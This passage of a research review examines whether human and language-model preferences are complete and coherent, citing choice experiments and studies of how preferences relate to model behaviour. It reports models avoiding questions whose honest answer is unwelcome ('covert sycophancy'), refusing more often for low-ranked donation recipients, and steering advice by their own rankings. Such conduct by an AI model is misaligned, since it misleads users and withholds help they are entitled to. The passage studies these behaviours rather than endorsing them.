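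Conditional preferences can leave a chooser worse off if the goods keep their value from one task to the next. Suppose a model manages a stock of supplies. It would give two units of B for one unit of A in one context, and one unit of A for one unit of B in another. A trader with one A can swap it for two Bs in the first context, then use one of them to buy the A back in the second. He gains a unit of B each time he repeats the trades, just as he could by exploiting a preference cycle. The trades might be worth the lost B if the model really needed A in the first context, but if only the style of the prompt had changed, the model would have lost supplies for nothing.

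Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate changes in what a model prefers from changes in what it thinks the user wants. Their results also don't show whether models construct a preference for each task or switch between a few fixed orderings. Trhlik and colleagues have released all the models' choices, so others could test this by fitting a few orderings to four of the five contexts and checking whether the same orderings, with new weights, fit the fifth.

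## Whether people and models have preferences between every pair of options

Suppose a woman has job offers from an orchestra and a law firm, and after a month of thinking she prefers neither. She may be indifferent, which means she considers the jobs equally good. Or she may have a preferential gap, which means she has no preference but doesn't consider them equally good either. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

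### The small-improvement test

Suppose the orchestra raises its offer by $500 a year. She prefers the new orchestra offer, $A^+$, to the old one, $A$. If she was indifferent between $A$ and the law firm's offer $B$, the raise should settle the matter:

$$A^+ \succ A \quad\text{and}\quad A \sim B \quad\Rightarrow\quad A^+ \succ B.$$

If she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent. This is the small-improvement test.

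The test assumes that her preferences are transitive and that she can detect the difference the raise makes when she compares such different jobs. She can easily see that one orchestra salary is higher than another. But if her sense of what the orchestra job is worth to her varies by thousands of dollars from day to day, she may report no preference after the raise because that difference is too small for her to detect.

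Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, describe how economists model gaps. The chooser has a set $U$ of utility functions, perhaps because she isn't sure how cautious to be, and a set $\Pi$ of probability estimates. She finds gamble $p$ at least as good as gamble $q$ only if every combination agrees:

$$p \succeq q \iff E_\pi[u(p)] \ge E_\pi[u(q)] \quad \text{for all } u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi.$$

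A person may hold several orderings of the options and prefer one option to another only when all the orderings agree. When they disagree about a pair, she has a gap in her preferences, and a small improvement to one of the options, $p$, may not be enough to make them all agree. If she instead picked one ordering at random for each question, she would always have an answer.

Gaps in her preferences need not leave her open to exploitation, because she can refuse any offer that is worse than one she has already given up. Without this rule, she could swap the improved orchestra offer for the law firm's, then swap that for the original orchestra offer, and end up $500 a year poorer, though neither swap went against her preferences.

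### Why forced choice hides gaps

When someone is forced to choose between jobs, her choice can't show that her preferences are incomplete. Danan points out in *Dissertation Abstract* (2005) that a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

Repeating the question doesn't help much. Suppose she picks each job half the time, and still does after the raise. She may have a gap and be choosing at random. But she may also have a stable utility for each job and a lot of noise. If her valuation of each job has an independent standard deviation of $10,000, the raise increases her chance of picking the orchestra only to

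$$\Phi\left(\frac{500}{\sqrt{10{,}000^2 + 10{,}000^2}}\right) \approx 51.4\%.$$

An experimenter would need thousands of answers to distinguish this from 50%.

### Letting people postpone the choice

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, either immediately or at a second session a week later. Committing immediately earned a small bonus, so an indifferent person should have committed. If someone preferred waiting to both the sure gain and the lottery, even with the bonus, the researchers inferred that the person could not rank the two. They concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. Danan adds that the amount of indecision was stable across lotteries of different riskiness.

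But people may have other reasons to wait. A student who will find out during the week whether she needs a new bicycle may want to keep her options open, even if she knows what she would choose in either case. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that the inference depends on an assumed link between indecision and wanting flexibility.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They showed people every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four received the chosen headset, and those who had deferred paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second.

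Of the 154 people who were allowed to defer, 35% did so at least once. Those who did deferred on nearly half of their menus, or about one menu in six across the whole group. People deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they couldn't try anything, as in the first, where they could try the headsets before their final choice. This suggests that they weren't deferring just to get information. A bigger concern is that 58 people in the first experiment deferred even when the menu contained only one headset. The main analysis excludes them, but their behaviour suggests that not all deferral comes from indecision between options.

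### Letting a random device choose

Cettolin and Riedl's experiment includes a test very close to a small-improvement test. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other had a known mixture, which changed by five balls between each of the 21 questions. Participants could pick either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

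Someone with a single estimate of the chance of winning from the unknown urn should be indifferent between the two urns at most once, because adding five winning balls to the known urn makes it strictly better. But if she thinks the unknown chance could be anywhere from 33% to 47%, she may have no preference when the known chance is 35%, 40% or 45%.

After excluding people who made clearly inferior choices, Cettolin and Riedl found that 48% of the remaining 35 participants chose the random device at least twice. In another experiment, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and only 10% did. This suggests that people could usually notice a change of five balls. When they instead raised the unknown urn's prize to €20, about 60% of participants used the device at least twice. Participants also used it at higher known chances of winning, as the theory of gaps predicts.

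Some people may simply like to randomize. An investor with complete preferences can prefer a mixture of shares and bonds to either alone, and a participant might like mixing the urns for a similar reason. In the published version of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl therefore claim only that repeated use of the randomizing device conflicts with complete preferences that also satisfy certainty independence, a condition that rules out some motives for mixing.

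Costa-Gomes and colleagues also ran a follow-up in which the device sometimes cost a small fee. They report that half of the people who used the device repeatedly were never willing to pay for it, which fits a gap in their preferences. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomizing. If about half of all participants use the device repeatedly, then the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants suggests gaps. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) also conclude that people randomize for several reasons, including indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

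### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti asked more directly, by having 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know. The researchers used the rankings, but not the "don't know" answers, to predict what each person would choose in a new question, and paid some participants according to the prediction. This gave people a reason to say they didn't know when they were unsure.

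| Experiment | Alternative to choosing | People who used it | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Defer for a fee | 35% at least once | About 16% |
| Cettolin and Riedl (€15 prize) | Let a random device choose | 48% at least twice | About 10% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Say "I don't know" | 39% at least once | About 3% |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable measures of how common gaps are. Cettolin and Riedl's figure, for example, includes some real indifference, and the options differed between experiments. When Nielsen and Rigotti disguised some payoffs with symbols and awkward formulas, 76% of a new group said "I don't know" at least once.

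People seemed to understand the difference between not knowing and being indifferent. When two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say "I don't know" about pairs of gambles with very different payoffs, and "the same" about more similar pairs.

Another check in the study resembles a small-improvement test. If someone doesn't know how gamble $p$ compares with gamble $r$, she shouldn't prefer $r$ to a gamble that always pays at least as much as $p$. When people in this position stated a strict preference between $r$ and the improved gamble, they chose the improved gamble 87% of the time. They chose it 89% of the time when they had ranked $p$ and $r$ the same, so this check doesn't distinguish gaps in preferences from indifference. A small-improvement test would count how often people still said "I don't know" after the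 improvement, but these percentages exclude those answers.

Nielsen and Rigotti also argue that most gaps in preferences come from people's uncertainty about their own tastes, such as how much risk to take, rather than about the odds. When they told people the odds, 37% still said "I don't know" at least once. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that repeated indifference almost disappeared without the urn whose odds were unknown. But Cettolin and Riedl's participants had an easier comparison, between a sure sum and a single prize with known odds.

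### Are people more consistent when they can decline to choose?

People with gaps in their preferences may contradict themselves if they have to choose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 71% of people who could defer made choices free of cycles and reversals, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the share of simulated random choosers who were consistent on the same menus, which reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4.

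Better evidence comes from a personality questionnaire that measured indecisiveness. Among the third of people who scored as most indecisive, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. We would expect this pattern if forcing a choice mainly affects people who have gaps in their preferences. However, a third experiment, which used lotteries, showed no overall difference in consistency between forced choices and choices people could defer.

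Nielsen and Rigotti had the same people answer both under forced choice and with the option to mark a pair as equal or unknown. Counting only strict preferences, choices violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases under forced choice and 1.7% when people had the extra options. Including violations that involved a stated indifference raised the second figure to 3.3%. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere marked as equal or unknown, but so did 22% of the transitive cases. Missing preferences and indifference therefore probably explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

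They also suggest in their abstract that up to 98% of people have some incompleteness. This figure counts anyone who stated a strict preference in one part of the experiment and chose the other gamble when forced to choose. People did this in 14% of cases. If someone states 45 strict preferences and reverses each with an independent probability of 14%, the chance of at least one reversal is $1 - 0.86^{45}$, or 99.9%. Ordinary noise could therefore produce the 98% even if everyone's preferences were complete. The 39% of people who said they didn't know are much better evidence of incompleteness.

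### Three meanings of completeness in language models

The completeness axiom requires that, for every pair of options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Researchers have used "completeness" for different properties of language models. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive a model is, and Buchanan and Foster measured whether it answers only with the letters it is offered.

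A model that lacks preferences between many pairs of options could still score well on both measures if it made every forced choice by a fixed habit, such as picking the option that mentions money. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has a preference between every pair.

### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure how each of 24 language models ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more. The ranking they call revealed came from the actions the model picked in 3,000 written dilemmas, which were hypothetical and had no consequences for the model. In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

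Many models chose a neutral answer when they could. On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. On the dilemmas, Llama models still mostly chose an action, but some small Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time.

The extra answers also changed how well the two rankings matched. When models had to pick a side on every question, the rank correlation varied widely between them. When they could be neutral about the abstract questions but not the dilemmas, the correlation rose for many models, including from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues explain that neutral answers filter out weak preferences, leaving a stated ranking based on stronger ones.

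When models could be neutral in both settings, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them. These low correlations could reflect too little data rather than conflicting preferences, because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. A model that is neutral in 98% of dilemmas leaves only 60 choices from which to rank 16 values, too few for a reliable ranking even if the model has clear priorities.

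A neutral answer doesn't necessarily mean that a preference is missing. "Equal preference", taken at face value, is a claim of indifference. Someone can reasonably answer "depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, even if they have a definite preference in every particular case. When a model gives that answer to a dilemma that describes the situation, it is more suggestive of a missing preference, but the model's choice may still depend on details the dilemma leaves out, or the model may have learned in training to avoid taking sides.

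Mahajan and colleagues didn't follow up neutral answers with a small-improvement test. The closest thing to that test in *Utility Engineering* is GPT-4o's choice between a car and various sums of money, but position bias could explain those answers, and the model couldn't answer "no preference".

A proper test could use the tasks of different lengths from *AI Revealed Preferences*. Researchers would find two unlike tasks between which a model reports no preference. They would then shorten one slightly, check that the model prefers the shorter version to the original, and ask it to choose between the shorter version and the other task. Repeating this with larger reductions would show how much shorter the task must be before the model prefers it to the other.

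### Reasoning about other people's missing preferences

Recognizing that someone else's preferences are incomplete is different from having complete preferences. A waiter with firm tastes in food may still wrongly assume that a customer who ordered fish over beef would also choose fish over lamb.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B could recognise when a description of someone's preferences leaves a question unsettled. They described people's preferences and asked questions such as whether a person prefers one item to another. The models were much less accurate when the description did not settle the answer, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. For example, when a person had ranked single items but not bundles, all four models usually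 assumed that she would prefer the bundle containing her favourite item, even if that bundle held only one item and the other held 20. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude to choose that answer when the description did settle the question.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite problem in newer models, which sometimes didn't act when they already had enough information. For example, if a third apartment is best however a group ranks the other two, an assistant can choose it without asking about that ranking. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided whether to act, ask a question or propose changing the constraints in 93% of tasks. In 303 of the 321 tasks it got wrong, it had enough information to act. In a separate set of matched pairs of tasks, spelling out the required form of the answer raised the share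 of pairs in which Astra made both decisions correctly from 77% to 98%, so the prompt probably caused some of the unnecessary questions.

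## Whether more capable models have more coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, but their models date from 2023 and 2024, and the models' answers had no consequences. Two 2026 studies tested newer models and got conflicting results. Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose, and found fewer preference cycles in more capable models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the outcomes in small steps and found that larger models were not reliably more coherent.

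### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on 20 models. In the first, a model chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or writing Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Models picked the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

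In the second experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. People had posted 180 of the questions on Quora. The researchers made another 20 by letting models write on any topic, then having a language model invent questions that would prompt similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of human question. Since a language model wrote all the leisure questions, this may partly be a preference for model-written text. Among the human questions, models tended to choose those that asked them to explain concepts and avoid those that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations.

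The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise identical question over it about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question never has to disappoint the person who asked it.

The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. The model chose one of two tasks and started work, and the researchers cut it off without warning after 300 tokens. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work, and to avoid real estate and retail.

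The researchers compared these choices with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. More capable models tended to have lower cycle rates on the Quora questions, where the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.67 with the index. They also tended to have stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 on Quora and 0.55 on GDPval. The Quora cycle trend held for six other measures, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.82. One of the six was the model's release date, at −0.69, so the cause could be anything developers have changed over time.

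The trends in cycles and strength are not independent evidence, because stronger preferences alone can make cycles rarer. Each model compared each pair only once, so some cycles come from noise, which reverses fewer choices when preferences are stronger. Doubling a Bradley–Terry chooser's scores for three options from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 cuts its cycle rate from 13% to 3% without changing its ranking. The more capable models may therefore have fewer cycles because their preferences are stronger, rather than because they are better ordered.

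### Position bias and the trend

Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first one will produce as many cycles as a model that picks at random, whatever its preferences. Several models came close to always picking the first option. On GDPval, Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias of 964 Elo, which multiplies the odds of choosing the first option by 257.

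The researchers removed position bias when they measured the strength of preferences, but not when they counted cycles. When they left out models with a position bias of 200 Elo or more (enough to raise the chance of choosing an option from 50% to 76%), the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60 across 14 models, and the GDPval correlation was only −0.25 across 13. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the GDPval correlation runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so a trend could still exist.

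Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent even if position bias causes the cycles. This is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model. But if we want to know whether its values are better ordered, position bias is a confound, and asking about every pair in both orders would address it better than dropping a third of the models.

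Reasoning is a second confound. The six least capable models answered without reasoning, while the six most capable always reasoned or could choose to. Position bias on GDPval averaged 417 Elo in the models that didn't reason and 101 in those that did or could, so reasoning may explain part of the apparent effect of capability.

### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Ajayi and colleagues argue that ranking a fixed list is a weak test of values. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) had already run a similar test, varying the intensity of a drawback that models had to weigh against earning points. Intensity had a statistically significant relationship with choice in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario.

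For the new test, Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check the order of the steps and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

They then asked each model two kinds of question. Some compared two steps of the same ladder. The others compared a step with one of 30 fixed statements about something else, 20 times per pair, with ten answers in each order. For each ladder and outside statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves:

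$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7.$$

A single dip, however small, fails this strict monotonicity test. Each model had 3,000 such curves.

| Model | Chose the better step, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves without a dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 98.5% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 99.2% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
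| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 94.2% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | – | 60.0% | – |

The models identified the better steps, but their choices often didn't reflect this when the alternative was something unrelated. Some of these failures are preference cycles, in which a model chooses step 5 over step 4, step 4 over an unrelated statement, and that statement over step 5. But a curve also fails if the win rate drops from 20 out of 20 to 18 out of 20, even though this doesn't reverse any preference.

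Strong stochastic transitivity would guarantee passing the strict test, but a Thurstonian chooser can violate that condition when some options are noisier than others. It can then fail the test even when its win rates are known exactly and every better step has a higher mean utility.

### What a coherent but noisy chooser would score

Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to pass nearly 100% of the time. Their example of a passing curve has win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If those were a chooser's true probabilities and she answered independently 20 times at each step, her observed win rates would be free of dips only about 40% of the time, even though the true probabilities rise at every step.

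This example probably overstates the noise in the experiment, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, and a model that doesn't reason will then usually repeat its answer. The remaining noise may come from the wording of each statement, which repeating the question can't average out. Suppose the steps are one unit of utility apart and the wording shifts each step by its own fixed amount, with a standard deviation of half a unit across steps. A chooser without position bias would pick the better step in about 98% of comparisons within the ladder, much like the real models. It would pass the strict test about 97% of the time against an outside statement worth about as much as the middle of the ladder.

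So wording noise of that size can't explain pass rates of 25% or 60%. Either the answers vary more than we would expect at temperature zero, or a step's value depends on what the model compares it with. The second possibility would fit the view that models construct preferences in response to the question. Two steps of the same ladder differ in only one respect, so the better one is obvious, but the model has much more to weigh when it compares a step with an unrelated alternative.

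The study's softer measures show that models do respond to the steps:

- A curve that never changes direction fits the win rates closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.93.
- A statistical test finds a reliable upward trend in 77% of curves.
- The position of a step helps predict choices that the researchers held back, in 95% of combinations of ladder and model.

None of these measures shows how many dips are noise. Ajayi and colleagues define a check that could help, but report no results from it. The check draws new answers at random using the observed win rates, and treats a violation as real if fewer than half of the new curves are free of dips. This would still be too harsh, because it would reject their own example of a passing curve, for which 40% of the new curves are free of dips. They could instead simulate choosers with a single fitted scale and count how often those fail, as Chawla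 and colleagues did in their test for several orderings.

The strict test can also be too lenient. A model that always picks the outside statement passes every time, because its curve is flat and has no dips. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of curves but had a reliable upward trend in only 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. Across the study's 16 model configurations, pass rates correlate at about −0.54 with the share of curves that have a reliable trend. A high pass rate may partly reflect preferences between topics so strong that improving an outcome seldom changes the model's choice.

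### How both results can be right

Wang and colleagues measured preference cycles among different tasks, and Ajayi and colleagues measured how models respond to graded changes in an outcome. A model can improve on one measure but not the other. Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models were more accurate at choosing the better step of a ladder, both with and without reasoning. But they were not consistently better on the strict test, where Mini beat the full-size model in both conditions.

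The studies also cover different ranges. Wang and colleagues' models run from 12 to 57 on the capability index and come from several generations. Ajayi and colleagues mainly compare three sizes of one model, and they don't use a capability score. A correlation of −0.67 accounts for only 45% of the variation between models, so a smaller model will sometimes be more coherent than a larger one even if the overall trend is real. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that Mini may have become more coherent through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but they don't test this.

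The results for Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in Wang and colleagues' study, are harder to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply follows capability. Without reasoning, it passed the strict test slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning (60.0% against 58.6%). More of its curves also had a reliable upward trend (81.5% against 66.3%), so flat curves can't explain its score.

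Larger models may also have clearer preferences because they have more information about the options. In the film experiment by Jee and Shaw, the larger model in each of four families favoured critically acclaimed but obscure films over commercial hits more strongly than the smaller one did. GPT-5.4 chose the obscure film 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano chose it 70.3% of the time. When the acclaimed film was also a hit, the two models chose it over a purely commercial one about equally often (90.2% and 89.5%). This suggests that the smaller model had less information about the obscure films. But in the Anthropic and Alibaba families, the larger model favoured both kinds of acclaimed film more strongly, so missing information doesn't fully explain the difference between larger and smaller models.

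### Reasoning before answering

Turning reasoning on raised strict monotonicity by 33 percentage points in GPT-5.4 Nano, 20 in Mini and 17 in the full-size model. With reasoning on, Nano scored higher than the full-size model did without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale.

That conclusion depends heavily on the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning added only 4 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 in Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 lost 9. The amount of reasoning may also have differed, since the researchers capped output at 150 to 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the other reasoning models. In all three GPT-5.4 models, the share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell by about 10 points when reasoning was on, so some of their gain may come from flatter curves.

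Reasoning seems more clearly useful when there is something to calculate. Tak and colleagues found that it helped models satisfy the axioms of expected utility. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that before fine-tuning, the smaller models misapplied the payoffs in 15–50% of cases even when they reasoned step by step. Fine-tuning them to reason cut these errors several-fold. Fine-tuning models to answer directly also reduced errors in all six models, so models can improve without being larger or giving longer answers.

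### What post-training changes

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Wang and colleagues had no base models, so they couldn't tell which stage produced the preferences they found.

Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, the base version of GLM-4.5. It passed the strict test on 10.1% of curves, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. But the researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B, rather than from its written answers. If they used those probabilities directly as win rates, there would be almost no ties, and the slightest dip would make a curve fail. They suggest that the base model's preferences ran in the wrong direction. This is hard to reconcile with their trend test, which detects only upward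 trends and detected one in 87.4% of the base model's curves.

Other researchers have measured decisiveness, using a score that depends on the size of a model's preferences. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fit Thurstonian utilities to choices among 500 items and compute the average of

$$|2P(x \succ y) - 1|,$$

where $P(x \succ y)$ is the fitted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. They report it as a percentage. A score of 0 means that every fitted choice is even, and 100 that every fitted choice is certain.

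This score doesn't measure transitivity, because a low score can mean either weak preferences or contradictory ones. Someone who follows one ranking 60% of the time on every pair satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but scores only 20. Someone who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A scores 0, because the best fit gives all three options the same utility. A low score can also mean position bias, if researchers average over both orders of presenting the options.

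Post-training has a large effect on this score. The released version of Qwen3-14B scored 65. Nutter and colleagues also trained the base version further on ordinary web text, then post-trained it lightly on 200,000 examples. The resulting model was the same size but scored only 18. OLMo-3-32B has two versions that were post-trained from the same starting point. The Instruct version scored 61, and the Think version, which reasons at length, scored 33. The researchers suspect that the format of the Think version's answers affected their tests of its beliefs, and the format may have affected this score too.

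More training can also reduce decisiveness. When Nutter and colleagues trained post-trained models on documents describing a hidden quirk, such as a special concern for animals, Qwen3-14B's average score fell from 65 to 33 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 85 to 42. The scores fell less, to 45 and 73, when they instead trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model. Capability can't account for the difference between the two methods, because the models scored similarly on standard tests after either one.

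In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported that decisiveness rises with capability within model families. It also rises across families, but not steadily among the most capable models. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Ren and colleagues likewise found more coherent utilities in larger models. Both findings resemble Mazeika and colleagues' original result, but they come from similar methods, so they don't resolve Ajayi and colleagues' objection.

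Post-training may affect what a model prefers as well as how consistently it chooses. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B have the same base weights, yet *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between their preferences over 15 outcomes. Llama's preferences were much closer to those of DeepSeek (0.60) and GPT (0.57). These results are provisional because Hermes and Llama need to be rerun with a higher limit on answer length.

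### The newest models

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable, in October 2026. They looked for contradictions rather than cycles. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so a coherent model should have no reason to vary its position. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

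The frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. They gave an average of 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency, and individual models gave a single position on 71–94% of questions. Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code. These gave about 1.1 to 2.3 times as many positions. When asked to describe itself, the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. It also scored 16 points lower on a test of school mathematics, so fine-tuning may have damaged more than its consistency.

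Because the questions are so clear, these results provide little evidence about choices between options with different advantages, where earlier tests found most of the incoherence. The study also cannot show much of a trend among frontier models, since nearly all of them score close to the maximum.

Graham and colleagues also dispute a finding by Hägele and colleagues that appears to contradict the trend towards greater coherence in more capable models. Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into systematic ones and noise, and found that noise made up a larger share in larger models and after longer reasoning. But noise can make up a larger share of errors even when the amount of noise falls. If a small model makes 40 systematic errors and 10 noisy ones, and a large model makes 5 of each, noise rises from 20% to 50% of errors although the number of noisy errors halves. When Graham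 and colleagues reanalysed the same data with more conventional measures of consistency, they found that larger models were more consistent on most of them.

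## Whether measured preferences predict what models do

Researchers worry about models' preferences mainly because preferences might guide action. A model that dislikes a charity could advise people not to give to it, refuse to help it, or do worse work for it. Coherent answers to a questionnaire don't show that any of this happens, and neither do the free-text answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected, since those also concerned hypothetical choices.

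### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for these effects in five frontier models from two unnamed developers (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). Each model compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients five times, and separately ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely in all five models, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

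The researchers then checked whether these preferences predicted what the models did in separate conversations with simulated users:

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Answering requests for advice with fewer refusals | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
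| Accuracy when correct answers earn a donation | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear relationship in two |

The correlations for advice are high partly because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt for choosing between two recipients also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own ranking. The result still matters because users may not know that the advice follows the model's existing ranking.

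More surprisingly, models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low. The researchers measured this by counting how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100. The models could have been reluctant to help those recipients. But controversial recipients might rank low and also make a model cautious, in which case the refusals may come from training on sensitive topics.

The researchers measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about written passages. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the winnings to a named recipient. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not how much. Averaging over thousands of questions removes most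 of the noise, so even a tiny trend can produce a high correlation. Another model's negative correlation was not significant by the study's threshold on these questions, but it was on a second set of 3,270.

Slama and colleagues also tried two sets of agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as a web search. They compared each model's success rate for its five most preferred recipients with its rate for its five least preferred, and found no significant differences. This test could have detected only large effects. The researchers ran 53 tasks from the GAIA benchmark five times for each recipient, which gave 1,325 attempts per group. If the attempts were independent and about half succeeded, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points. For the 16 hacking challenges, the difference would have had to be about 10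 points to give them the same chance. They would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

In all of these tests the model really did give the advice or attempt the task, but the competitions and donations were fictional.

### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, such as 1,000 people from a given country or 60 giant pandas. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so these models had the kind of orderly ranking that Mazeika and colleagues describe.

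Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes.

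| Version being tested | Compared with | How often it won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, and it didn't help more when the gap in utility was larger. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result. The models did the tasks, but as in the previous study, nobody funded the prizes.

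### Weak preferences, disbelief or full effort

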